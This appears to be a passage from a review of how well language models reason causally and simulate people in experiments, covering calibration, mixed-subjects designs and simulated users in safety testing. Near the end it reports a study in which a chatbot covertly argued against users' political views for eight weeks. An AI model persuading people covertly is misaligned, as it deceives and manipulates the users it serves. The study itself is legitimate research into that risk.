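Explanations in the training data can help too. In another test, the rewarded object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the records fitted three different rules. Networks also trained to predict explanations about shape chose by shape when the features no longer coincided. Lampinen and colleagues then gave Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, a prompt containing four examples of experiments. It could generalise to a feature that had never been relevant in those examples, but only if the examples included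 explanations or written reasoning.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on similar tasks and gave the variables random names so that recall couldn't help. With data from well-controlled experiments, one mid-range model found the correct causes in 14 of 15 cases. The models did much worse when they had to plan the experiments themselves. In the simpler version of the task, 94% of the traceable errors came from designing the experiments rather than interpreting the results. The tasks contained no hidden variables, so they were easier in that respect than most real problems.

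### The "causal parrots" objection

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, accept that text contains causal knowledge but deny that reciting it makes a model causal. In their example, someone could work out that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many cities and mountain ranges. A language model can get the same fact from Wikipedia without analysing any measurements.

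Zečević and colleagues describe a structural causal model whose variables are causal facts about some other system. Samples from it are ordinary observational data, which a language model can learn by prediction, but each sample contains a statement about what causes what. They suggest that language models may exploit this as a "loop hole" in the causal hierarchy theorem, because the data contain the causal assumptions. They conjecture that language models do this whenever they answer a causal question correctly.

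Someone who just wants to know an effect needs a true answer, and it matters little whether the model understands it. Zečević and colleagues themselves say that a correct causal fact counts wherever the model got it. But a model that learns from text also learns false claims. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person, with a correlation of 0.79, and national wealth is a likely explanation. Training text can include articles that credit the chocolate as well as articles that explain the mistake.

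Recitation also works only for treatments that somebody has already studied, but people often want to simulate treatments that nobody has tried. The objection's practical importance therefore depends on how well models predict results they could not have read.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that copes well with enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, regardless of how the agent was trained.

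An agent makes a decision to maximise an expected payoff U. A shift σ is an intervention on the environment, such as fixing a variable at one value or reversing a yes-or-no variable. Let π be the agent's policy after the shift and π\* the best possible policy. The agent's regret is at most δ if

E^π[U] ≥ E^π\*[U] − δ

The theorem assumes that this holds for a very large set of shifts, including changes to every variable in the environment and random mixtures of such changes. The agent knows which shift has occurred. The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, and that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. The last condition holds for predicting the weather but not for treating a patient.

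Under these assumptions, the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities of all variables that influence the payoff. The reconstruction is exact when δ is zero. For small δ, it may miss weak causal links, and the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ. As with the causal hierarchy theorem, the exceptions have measure zero.

The two worlds with identical coaching-app records can illustrate the method of proof. Imagine an agent that bets on whether a randomly chosen person exercises, and always bets on the likelier answer. The shift gives everyone the app and then prevents a random share s of people from exercising. The agent should change its bet from "exercises" to "doesn't exercise" when

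(1 − s) × P(Y | do(A)) = 0.5

If the app works, P(Y | do(A)) is 0.62, and the agent changes its bet when s reaches 19%. If the app does nothing, the probability is 0.50, and preventing even a few people from exercising is enough to change the agent's bet. Anyone who knows the value of s at which the agent changes its bet can therefore calculate P(Y | do(A)), even if the agent never states it.

The theorem doesn't show that language models are robust in this sense. Richens and Everitt also point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. An agent with only the coaching-app records can't tell the two worlds apart, so it can't bet well in both. The theorem therefore complements the causal hierarchy theorem.

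Simulating a person also differs from the theorem's setting because the agent in the theorem knows that an intervention has occurred, while a role-play prompt may leave this unclear. A model could therefore contain the right causal information and still return samples of the people who usually use the app.

Richens and Everitt expect that the result also holds when decisions affect the environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on that case.

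### Recalling, forecasting and role-playing

A user can get an estimate of the coaching app's effect from a language model in several ways. The user can ask what a published trial found, which requires the model to recall the result. The user can also describe a trial that nobody has run and ask the model to forecast the result. Or the user can have the model play participants with and without the app, then compare the two groups' answers.

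Role-play is prone to user drift. A forecast is less prone to it because the question is plainly about an intervention, but the forecast may still be wrong if the model has learned too little about such apps. Recalling the result of a trial avoids both problems if the trial was sound and the model reports it correctly.

Tests of accuracy use different methods, so their results aren't directly comparable. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, compared forecasts of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecast and actual effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts, and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, the previous generation.

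In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) examined experiments in everyday settings rather than surveys. *The AI interviewer* reports that the predictions were right for about 78% of 276 economics experiments. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that they were less accurate for studies about gender or studies conducted outside Western countries.

### Seventy survey experiments

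The best-known test of role-play is a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 simulated the participants' responses, and the researchers compared the simulated groups to predict each treatment's effect. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters.

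The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It confirms the strong correlation and reports that widely used models with public weights also did well. It also adds 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many treatments at once. The correlations there were lower, but still comparable to those of expert forecasters.

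The predicted effects were consistently too large. The economist Steve Bickley, commenting on the *Nature* paper, puts them at about twice the real size. As with the emulated drug trials, the correlation can be high despite this kind of error. If three messages really change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1. A charity could use such a model to choose the best message but would be misled about whether that message was worth the cost. Bickley also notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

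Models also seem to be worse at predicting how an effect depends on circumstances. *The AI interviewer* describes a study that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The simulations recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, a coaching app might help only people who are already motivated.

### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

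Researchers often can't compare a simulated effect with a real one, because nobody has run the experiment. They may instead check whether the simulated answers look like real people's answers. Zonghan Li and Feng Ji tested whether this check is a good substitute in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*.

A simulation can match real average responses more closely than another and still estimate an effect less accurately. Suppose average support for a policy is 60 out of 100 without a message and 62 with it. One simulation gives 50 and 60, and another gives 40 and 42. The first is closer in both groups, but it puts the effect at 10 points instead of 2. The second is 20 points too low in both groups but gets the effect right.

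Li and Ji used a randomised experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. It tested 11 ways of encouraging concern about climate change, such as telling people about the scientific consensus or having them write a letter to a future generation. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and the effort people put into a task that paid for planting trees. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku each simulated every participant from a profile.

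The researchers compared these models with two ordinary regressions fitted to human data. Response error is the average gap between a simulated and a real person's answer, and effect error is the gap between the predicted and the actual treatment effect. Both are in points on a 100-point scale:

| | Response error | Effect error |
|---|---|---|
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |
| Language models, profile only | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |

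The models' response error was on average 1.07 times that of the regressions, but their effect error was 2.10 times as large. The regressions had the advantage of learning from the human data. Still, someone who checked only the responses would have thought the two approaches were about equally good.

Choosing a prompt for its realism often made the estimated effects less accurate. Li and Ji first tried several prompts on people who had received no treatment, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. The most realistic answers came from a prompt that included the answers of six similar people. When they used this prompt for the whole experiment, the error in the estimated effects rose in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions about tree planting, it rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

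Another prompt had the model reason from a person's values and beliefs to their behaviour. It reduced the effect error in 8 of the 9 combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall, but the response error sometimes fell and sometimes rose. Choosing the prompt with the most realistic responses would therefore often have missed this one.

Prompting the model to reason from values improved the simulated effects but worsened a known fault, the excessive link between attitudes and behaviour. Among real participants, belief and tree planting had a correlation of only 0.11. With GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was 0.39 for the basic prompt and 0.75 for the values prompt. The excessive link can't be the whole reason for the wrong effects, since the effects improved as the link became stronger.

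Li and Ji found a similar mismatch between realism and accuracy in two more climate experiments, with 20,785 people in total. All three models were small, and larger or newer ones may estimate effects better. The experiments also covered only climate. Even with these limitations, realism is not a safe substitute for checking the effects.

The same caution applies to models trained to imitate participants. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies outside the training data, the best model's predictions matched the distributions of human responses 36% better. This is a large gain in realism, but a separate test is needed to show how accurately the model predicts the effects found in experiments.

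### Simulated experiments and direct questions

*Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024) tests whether a simulation is still needed if a model has already learned how people behave and can be asked directly. Its system uses GPT-4 as both researcher and subject. Given a situation, the system proposes an outcome and its causes as a structural causal model. It then creates simulated people who differ in the proposed causes, lets them interact and estimates how much each cause affects the outcome.

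The researchers simulated experiments in four situations: bargaining over a mug, a bail hearing, a job interview and an art auction. They then described the experiments to GPT-4 and asked it to predict the 12 estimated effects. It got the direction right for 10 of them, but its predictions were on average 13.2 times the size of the simulated effects. Without the largest overestimate, the average was still 5.3 times.

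The auction allowed a comparison with economic theory. Three bidders each had a private budget between $50 and $350, and the theory predicts that the price will end up at the second-highest budget. The table shows how far different predictions were from the simulated prices. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error:

| Prediction | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
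| GPT-4, asked directly | 8,628 | $93 |
| GPT-4, given the equation fitted to other auctions | 1,505 | $39 |
| The fitted equation alone | 725 | $27 |
| Auction theory | 128 | $11 |

The simulation produced a pattern that GPT-4 did not output when prompted directly. Even with the fitted equation in its prompt, GPT-4 did worse than the equation alone.

This table uses the simulation as its standard, not human behaviour. Agreement with auction theory is a good sign for the auction, but the other three experiments had no such check. The auction also suited role-play because the prompts stated each bidder's budget, which according to the theory is all that matters for the price, so drift in other traits could do little harm. *Bias Cascade* found the opposite pattern, with direct questions doing better than simulations, so neither method seems better in general.

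### Leaked results and publication bias

If an experiment's result was in the training text, a model may predict it correctly by recalling it. This is fine for someone who only wants to know a published result. But accuracy on such experiments is weak evidence that the model can predict the effects of new treatments, which have no results to recall.

Hewitt and colleagues therefore separately analyzed studies that nobody had published or posted online before GPT-4's training cutoff. The correlation for these was 0.90 in the working paper and stayed high in the *Nature* version. This is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't simply recalling results, and it weakens the "causal parrots" objection, although the model may have read about similar experiments. The check has to be repeated for every new model, because studies that were new to GPT-4 may be in its successors' training data.

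A language model can recall the literature perfectly and still give the wrong effect. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, October 2026) reported on a large replication project covering fields such as economics, education and political science. Findings can fail to replicate for many reasons, including publication bias, which arises when journals are more likely to publish striking results.

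Suppose a message increases exercise by 2 points. Many teams test it, and each team's estimate has a standard error of 2 points. If journals publish only statistically significant increases, an estimate has to exceed about 3.9 points to be published. About one in six studies meets this threshold, and the average published effect is about 5 points. A model that learned this literature perfectly would predict an effect about two and a half times the true effect.

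A test based on the same literature wouldn't reveal the error, because the exaggerated prediction would match the exaggerated results. The 70 survey experiments are a better test because their researchers registered them in advance, which makes it harder to report only the striking results. Publication bias in the training text might therefore explain part of GPT-4's twofold overestimate, but user drift and the tendency to agree with a persuasive message could also contribute.

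## Using human experiments to correct simulated effects

If GPT-4's predicted effects were always twice the real size, a researcher could halve them. But only with results from real people could the researcher know that the factor is two and check whether it also applies to the next treatment. Researchers can use human results to correct a simulation, or they can run an experiment with people and use the simulation only to make the experiment's estimates more precise.

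### When the errors cancel

An effect is a difference between two arms, so an error that is the same in both arms drops out. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a model of this that Perkowski proposed in 2025. Let Yᵢ(a) be what person i would do under treatment a. The simulated response is

Ŷᵢ(a) = Yᵢ(a) + ηᵢ + βₐ + noise

Here ηᵢ is an error specific to the person, and βₐ is an error specific to the arm. If the same people appear in both arms, ηᵢ cancels, and the simulated effect differs from the true one by β₁ − β₀. The simulated average effect is therefore correct if β₁ = β₀, however large the errors in each arm are.

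User drift breaks this condition. For the coaching app that does nothing, the numbers are:

| | With the app | Without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Simulation with equal bias | 62% | 62% | 0 |
| Simulation with user drift | 62% | 38% | 24 points |

Both simulations are off by 12 points in each arm, but drift gives the two errors opposite signs. The drifting simulation would look better in a check of the overall exercise rate, because its errors cancel and leave the correct average of 50%.

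Perkowski also considers errors that multiply, so that the simulated response contains ηᵢβₐ instead of ηᵢ + βₐ. The average of ηᵢ(β₁ − β₀) then has to be zero. Suppose a model overstates young people's exercise by 10 points and understates older people's by 10, but only when the app is in the prompt. If the two groups are the same size, the average effect is right but the effect for each group is wrong. If 70% are young, the average effect is 4 points too high.

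Negative controls can reveal that the arms differ, but they don't measure β₁ − β₀ for the outcome itself. That takes human outcomes.

### The model's answer as a surrogate

Medical researchers often use a surrogate, such as a laboratory measurement, in place of an outcome that is slow or expensive to observe. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren of Spotify treat a language model's answer as a surrogate. An A/B test is a randomised comparison of two versions of a product or web page.

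If simulated answers had the same distribution as human ones in each arm, any standard analysis would give the right effect. Such a match is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a model rates customers as "high" or "low" according to how likely they are to exercise. In earlier experiments, 60% of the real customers rated high exercised, and 40% of those rated low. For a new message, the model rates 70% of customers high with the message and 50% without it. The ratings differ by 20 points, but the earlier results convert them into rates of exercise:

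With the message: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

Without it: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50

The estimated effect is 4 points. This conversion is called calibration. With S for the model's answer and X for the person's recorded traits, the calibration function is

μ(x, s) = E[Y | X = x, S = s]

Researchers estimate it from human data and then apply it to the simulated experiment:

effect = E[μ(X, S) | A = 1] − E[μ(X, S) | A = 0]

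Persson and colleagues prove that this equals the human effect under two conditions. One is surrogacy, which means that once we know a person's traits and the model's answer, also knowing the treatment doesn't help us predict what the person will do. Surrogacy would fail if the message came with a gym discount that the prompt left out. If the discount added 3 points at either rating, the true effect would be 7 points instead of 4.

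The other condition, comparability, requires the relationship between the model's answers and human behaviour to stay the same in the new experiment. It would fail if the new message were a joke that led the model to give customers high ratings without making the customers exercise more. The earlier data must also cover the combinations of traits and answers that occur in the new experiment.

Calibration can remove user drift when people have already tried the treatment. In a trial of the useless app, each participant might have a simulated counterpart whose persona doesn't mention motivation. More counterparts exercise with the app than without it, but 50% of the real participants exercise, whether or not their counterparts do. The calibration function therefore turns either answer into 50%, and the apparent effect disappears. If the researchers reused this calibration for an app that works,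 it would still turn every answer into 50%, and they would miss the effect.

Random variation in the model's answers causes a separate problem. With a linear calibration, Persson and colleagues show that it shrinks the estimated effect by the factor

R = V / (V + σ²/K)

where V is the variance of the model's average answer among people with the same recorded traits, σ² is the variance between repeated answers to the same prompt, and K is the number of answers averaged. If V and σ² are equal, a single answer per person recovers half of the effect and an average of ten recovers 91%.

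### Checking the calibration

If surrogacy holds, calibrated predictions should match human outcomes on average in each arm. Researchers can check this with a moment test on people whose data they didn't use for the calibration. Suppose the predictions for the treated arm average 54%, but 57% of the people in it exercise. A 3-point gap with a standard error of 1 point is strong evidence against surrogacy or the fitted calibration. Passing the test doesn't prove surrogacy.

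Persson and colleagues also derive a worst-case bound for when the old and new data overlap poorly. Let TVₐ be the total variation distance between the two data sets in arm a, measured on traits and model answers together, and let B be the largest possible size of the outcome. The calibrated effects in the two data sets can then differ by at most

2B(TV₀ + TV₁)

The bound takes the calibration function as given, so it doesn't cover changes in how people behave when the model's answer stays the same. Such changes are often the greater worry with a new treatment.

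### Headlines phrased as questions

Persson and colleagues tested their method on archived experiments from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article between 2013 and 2015. They selected 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. They had GPT-4o-mini predict how often a typical user would click on each headline, and averaged ten answers per headline. They then calibrated these predictions with a straight-line formula and with two methods that can fit more complicated relationships by combining many decision trees.

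| | Effect of a question on the click rate, in percentage points | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 | 100% |
| Raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The paper concludes that the tree-based methods closed the gap between the simulated and human effects, because the remaining difference is within sampling error. But their estimates are still only about two-thirds of the human effect, and the data are too noisy to distinguish a full correction from a partial one. The raw predictions were too small here, whereas GPT-4's were too large in the survey experiments, so no single correction factor would work for both.

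For the moment test, the researchers calibrated on the earliest 80% of the tests and checked the results on the rest. The linear method was off by 3.8 standard errors, and the tree-based methods by 1.4 and 1.6. Because the researchers pooled the two arms, this version checks only the overall click rate, and opposite errors in the two arms could cancel unnoticed, as in the drifting simulation of the app.

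The worst-case bound was too loose to be useful. It came to 3.30, but click rates lie between 0 and 1, so no estimate of an effect could be off by more than 2. Assuming that no headline gets clicks from more than 5% of visitors lowers the bound to about 0.165 (16.5 percentage points), which is still 140 times the human effect. The actual error from the change in period was at most 0.013 percentage points.

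Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* calls Upworthy a near-ideal case. The treatments are short, similar texts, and language models were trained on a great deal of writing about what makes a headline engaging. The archive also holds thousands of similar experiments to calibrate on, which few companies have. However, a calibration may stop working within months because developers keep updating their models.

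### Treatments that people haven't tried

Testing surrogacy for a new treatment requires the human outcomes the simulation was meant to replace. Past experiments can show that a calibration fails, but not that it will work for a different treatment. Persson and colleagues conclude that the method is hardest to justify where it would save the most.

A calibration learned from familiar treatments can fail on a new one. The paper illustrates this with artificial data, though not very convincingly. Its calibration missed a new treatment's effect of 0.72 by 0.14, but it also missed the familiar effect of 0.30 by 0.12, a larger relative error. The argument doesn't depend on this example, since a new treatment can always affect people in a way that the model's answers don't reflect.

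Training the model on a company's own user records may not help much unless those records include labelled experiments that resemble the new one. A small pilot with real users provides more direct evidence. Persson and colleagues suggest choosing its size by weighing the drawbacks of exposing users against the expected harm from a wrong decision. A large pilot is most justified when mistakes would be serious and the treatment is unlike earlier ones.

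### Validating a simulator and then substituting it

Many researchers compare a simulator with people in a few experiments, then use it in place of people in other experiments without a statistical correction. Hullman and colleagues describe the checks these researchers rely on, which include comparing the direction or size of effects and testing whether readers can tell simulated answers from human ones. Of 53 studies in a recent review, only one, by Hewitt and colleagues, compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with people's predictions.

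Even a high success rate on such checks doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels matched human ones 90% of the time. When researchers used the labels in a regression, the estimate was off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Infrequent errors can bias an estimate this much if they depend on the variable under study.

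Substituting simulated responses for human data is safe if the model's errors don't affect the estimate of interest and the validation results carry over to the new scenarios. The first condition is very hard to establish without human data on the new question, and a researcher who has that data has little need for the simulation. The second is doubtful if the validation scenarios were in the training data.

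### Mixed-subjects designs

In a mixed-subjects design, researchers still randomise real people and record what they do. A model then predicts outcomes for these participants and for many more people from the same population who don't take part. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) treats the predictions as extra measurements, not as substitutes for people.

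For each arm, the estimated average outcome is

Ȳ + λ(S̄ₑ − S̄ₚ)

Ȳ is the participants' average outcome, S̄ₚ is the average prediction for those participants, and S̄ₑ is the average prediction for the extra people under the same treatment. The weight λ determines how much the predictions count. The estimated effect is the difference between the arms.

Suppose 52% of the participants who were given the useless app exercise. The model predicts 64% for them and 62% for the extra people, which suggests that the participants happen to be slightly more active than the population. With λ = 0.5, the estimate becomes 52 + 0.5 × (62 − 64) = 51%.

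The model's predictions are far too high, but user drift raises both predicted averages equally, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The two averages come from the same model, prompt and population, so they differ only by chance, and the correction is zero on average. This would be true even if the model answered at random. Because the bias cancels within each arm, it doesn't have to be equal across arms.

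The extra people must come from the same population as the participants. They could be other customers on the list from which the researchers randomly drew the participants, but personas that a model invented would probably differ. The model also must not have trained on the participants' answers. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) adds that predictions should use only information from before the treatment, with no access to actual assignments or outcomes.

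### How the correlation sets the saving

Let n be the number of participants in an arm, m the number of extra people and ρ the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes within the arm. The manual for van Loon and Kanopka's software package, *mixedsubjects* (2026), gives the best weight, which simplifies to

λ = [Cov(Y, S) / Var(S)] × m / (m + n)

With this weight, the variance of the arm's estimated average is

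[Var(Y) / n] × [1 − ρ² m / (m + n)]

The first factor is the variance without predictions, and the second shows how much the predictions reduce it. The table applies this to an experiment that would need 1,000 participants without predictions. It assumes equal correlations in both arms and ten extra people per participant. The prices, $5 for a human response and $0.01 for a prediction, are from van Loon and Kanopka's *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026).

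| Correlation | Participants needed for the same precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 1,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.2 | 964 | $4,926 |
| 0.3 | 918 | $4,691 |
| 0.5 | 773 | $3,950 |
| 0.7 | 555 | $2,836 |
| 0.9 | 264 | $1,349 |

The reduction in sample size depends on the square of the correlation, so weak predictions help very little, even in large numbers. With a correlation of 0.2 and unlimited predictions, the experiment would still need 960 people.

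The relevant correlation is between individuals, but the 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues reported is between the effects of different treatments. A model can predict average effects well while predicting poorly who will respond. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between the twins and the same people on 164 new outcomes.

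The gains so far are accordingly modest. In an experiment on moral dilemmas that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions was at most as informative as having 11,275 human decisions. By the formula above, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between predictions and decisions. Better models may bring larger gains, but people often answer the same question differently on different days, which limits how well any model can predict their answers.

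The weight λ matters when predictions are poor. If predictions vary as much as the outcomes but have a correlation of 0.2 with them, and there are ten extra people per participant, fixing λ at 1 would give an unbiased estimate with 70% more variance than one that ignored the model. Researchers can avoid this by estimating λ from half of the participants, applying it to the other half, and then swapping the halves. If the predictions are useless, the estimated λ will usually be close to zero. With few participants, however, the estimate of λ is uncertain, and the usual confidence intervals rely on reasonably large samples.

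A trial can also use predictions without recruiting more participants. Researchers can adjust for each participant's predicted outcome, as they would for age, or use the predictions to group similar participants before randomising, as *Leveraging LLMs to Improve Experimental Design* (2025) proposes. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* reports that language models can beat standard methods when there is a lot of text to learn from. But on one technology platform, they added little to data on users' earlier behaviour.

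### Exploring without human data

Before researchers recruit participants, simulations can still help them find confusing questions, think of new treatments or choose which of a hundred messages to test. A wrong answer at this stage does less harm, because a human experiment will test whatever they select.

In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026) tried such screening on 40 past marketing tests. Simulated shoppers who rated both designs side by side predicted the better one in 75% of the click tests and 80% of the subscription tests. When each shopper rated only one design at a time, accuracy was only 40% and 45%. The researchers suggest the shoppers need something to compare a design with. Showing both designs together also keeps the simulated person the same, which could reduce user drift. The results are probably somewhat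 optimistic because there were only 20 tests of each type, the researchers excluded tests with unclear outcomes, and they chose the best format using the same tests.

Whether it helps to screen ideas with a simulation depends on how many bad ideas the simulation rejects. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human study had found none. Suppose that 10 out of 100 ideas work, and a simulation passes 81% of the good ideas and 83% of the bad ones. About 8 good ideas and 75 bad ones would pass, so roughly 10% of those that pass would work, about the same as before screening. If the simulation passed only 30% of the bad ideas, this would rise to 23%. Ranking ideas by predicted effect and testing the best few may therefore be more useful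 than selecting every idea with a significant simulated effect.

Using a simulated effect to choose a study's sample size is riskier. The required number of participants is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a prediction twice the true size leads to a study a quarter as large as it should be. Stanford GSB describes a simulation with 20,000 artificial users that repeated a 2010 Facebook experiment on voter turnout. The simulation correctly showed that a message mentioning social connections worked better than a plain one, but it greatly overestimated the effect.

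Researchers can also use a model to test their study plans rather than to predict the result. In *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman suggests having the model generate data under different assumptions, such as a small effect or one that varies widely between people. The researchers can then check whether their planned analysis would work under each assumption. The generated data only have to be possible, so this works even if the model can't predict what people will do.

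## Simulated people in safety research

Safety researchers use language models in place of people in three main ways. Simulated users talk to an assistant so that developers can see how it treats them. Researchers use simulated targets of persuasion to estimate how far a chatbot might change people's minds. Simulated judges read arguments between AI systems and decide which side is right, which helps researchers study how people could supervise AI on questions they can't answer themselves. In each case, the AI system under test is real and only the person is simulated. An assistant's replies to a simulated user are therefore direct evidence about the assistant, but the simulated user's reactions are only predictions of how a person would react.

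### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

Suppose a developer makes an assistant blunter and wants to know whether this harms more users. The causal question is how many of the same people would come to harm with each version. The trait most likely to drift is resilience. People are often blunter with someone who can take it, so blunt replies may lead the model to simulate a hardier user. With invented figures, the result could look like this:

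| | Gentle version | Blunt version |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users who come to harm | 10% | 30% |
| Other users who come to harm | 1% | 1% |
| Vulnerable share of real users | 20% | 20% |
| Vulnerable share of simulated users | 30% | 5% |
| All real users who come to harm | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| All simulated users who come to harm | 3.7% | 2.5% |

The change more than doubles harm to real users, but harm falls by a third in the simulation. Back-door adjustment would give the right answer if every persona stated whether the user was vulnerable and the model simulated the user accordingly.

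Even the drifting simulation can reveal the problem. In 1,000 conversations with the blunt version, about 15 vulnerable users come to harm, and the developer can read what the assistant wrote to them. One such case is enough to show that the failure can occur, so the mix of simulated users doesn't matter. The developer could make every simulated user vulnerable to find more cases, as long as nobody reports the resulting frequency as the rate in real use. The developer mainly needs to check whether a real person might plausibly send the messages that led to the failure.

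Finding no failures is weaker evidence. If the true rate were 0.3%, a run of 1,000 independent conversations would contain no failures only 5% of the time, so a clean run suggests a lower rate. But this limit applies to the users the model simulates. If the failure occurs only with a kind of user the model rarely produces, the rate among real users could be much higher.

### Simulated and real users

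In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The agent serving them was always GPT-5.2, which completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

The simulated customers were easier to serve. They tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, whereas people often left something out. About 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. People also complained more directly. These differences matter for a safety test because an assistant may be most likely to respond badly to someone who is confused or angry.

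These figures concern a single agent. In a comparison of two agents, some of the error might cancel, but cooperative users can also hide a difference between them. If one agent asks for a missing order number and the other guesses it, they will do equally well with customers who always supply the number. A simulation with such customers would not show the benefit of a safeguard that makes an agent ask before acting.

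Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the conversations. Its ratings were higher than people's for how human the agent seemed and for willingness to use it again, but slightly lower for task completion. In a small test, the researchers gave a simulator a description of how real customers behave. Some of its behavior became more realistic, but its overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

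*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a causal comparison, because its assistants varied. The researchers collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants. People chose a maths problem or a document to write, and the researchers assigned them an assistant at random. GPT-4o then played the users, and a second copy rated the assistants. The correlation between the simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents with a basic prompt, and rose to 0.77 and 0.70 with a detailed profile of each user. A simulated maths conversation cost about $0.09, compared with $5.33 for a real one.

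These correlations may overstate how well the simulation compares assistants. The researchers calculated them over 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type. Part of the agreement could arise because hard problems get lower ratings with any assistant. The researchers also extracted the profiles from the same conversations that the simulation was meant to reproduce. The best profile for maths described how the person interacted, including how often they asked for clarification. A confusing tutor would prompt more such requests, so the profile may contain clues about the tutor's quality. This resembles adjusting for a trait that the treatment has already changed. Dou and colleagues later ranked 18 assistants using the same set of profiles for each, which is a fairer design.

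Both studies measured how well assistants helped people, and agreement on helpfulness doesn't establish agreement on harm. For harm, the proportion of unusual users may matter more than whether a typical conversation looks real. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) therefore compares whole distributions of behaviour, using about 1,000 real dialogues from 16 domains. It argues that judging dialogues one at a time can miss patterns across the whole set. Every simulated conversation might look plausible even if the set contained far too few people in distress.

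### Persuasion experiments with people

Large randomised experiments have measured how much chatbots persuade people, so researchers can check whether a simulation reproduces the results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader. In the fourth, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children.

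In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied everyday use instead. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted the conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

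| Treatment and comparison | Effect |
|---|---|
| *Hackenburg and colleagues* | |
| AI, compared with a neutral chat | 13.9 points |
| Elite debaters, compared with a neutral chat | 8.3 points |
| AI held to human speed and length, compared with coached elite debaters | 0.0 points |
| AI, compared with a neutral chat, 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 points |
| AI, compared with professional fundraisers | 14.7p more of each £1 |
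| *Velez and colleagues* | |
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 1 point |
| One open conversation | 21 points |

Points mean different things in the two studies. Hackenburg and colleagues used the average on the 100-point scale, while Velez and colleagues reported changes in the share of people who sided with the chatbot on a proposal for $1,500 a month.

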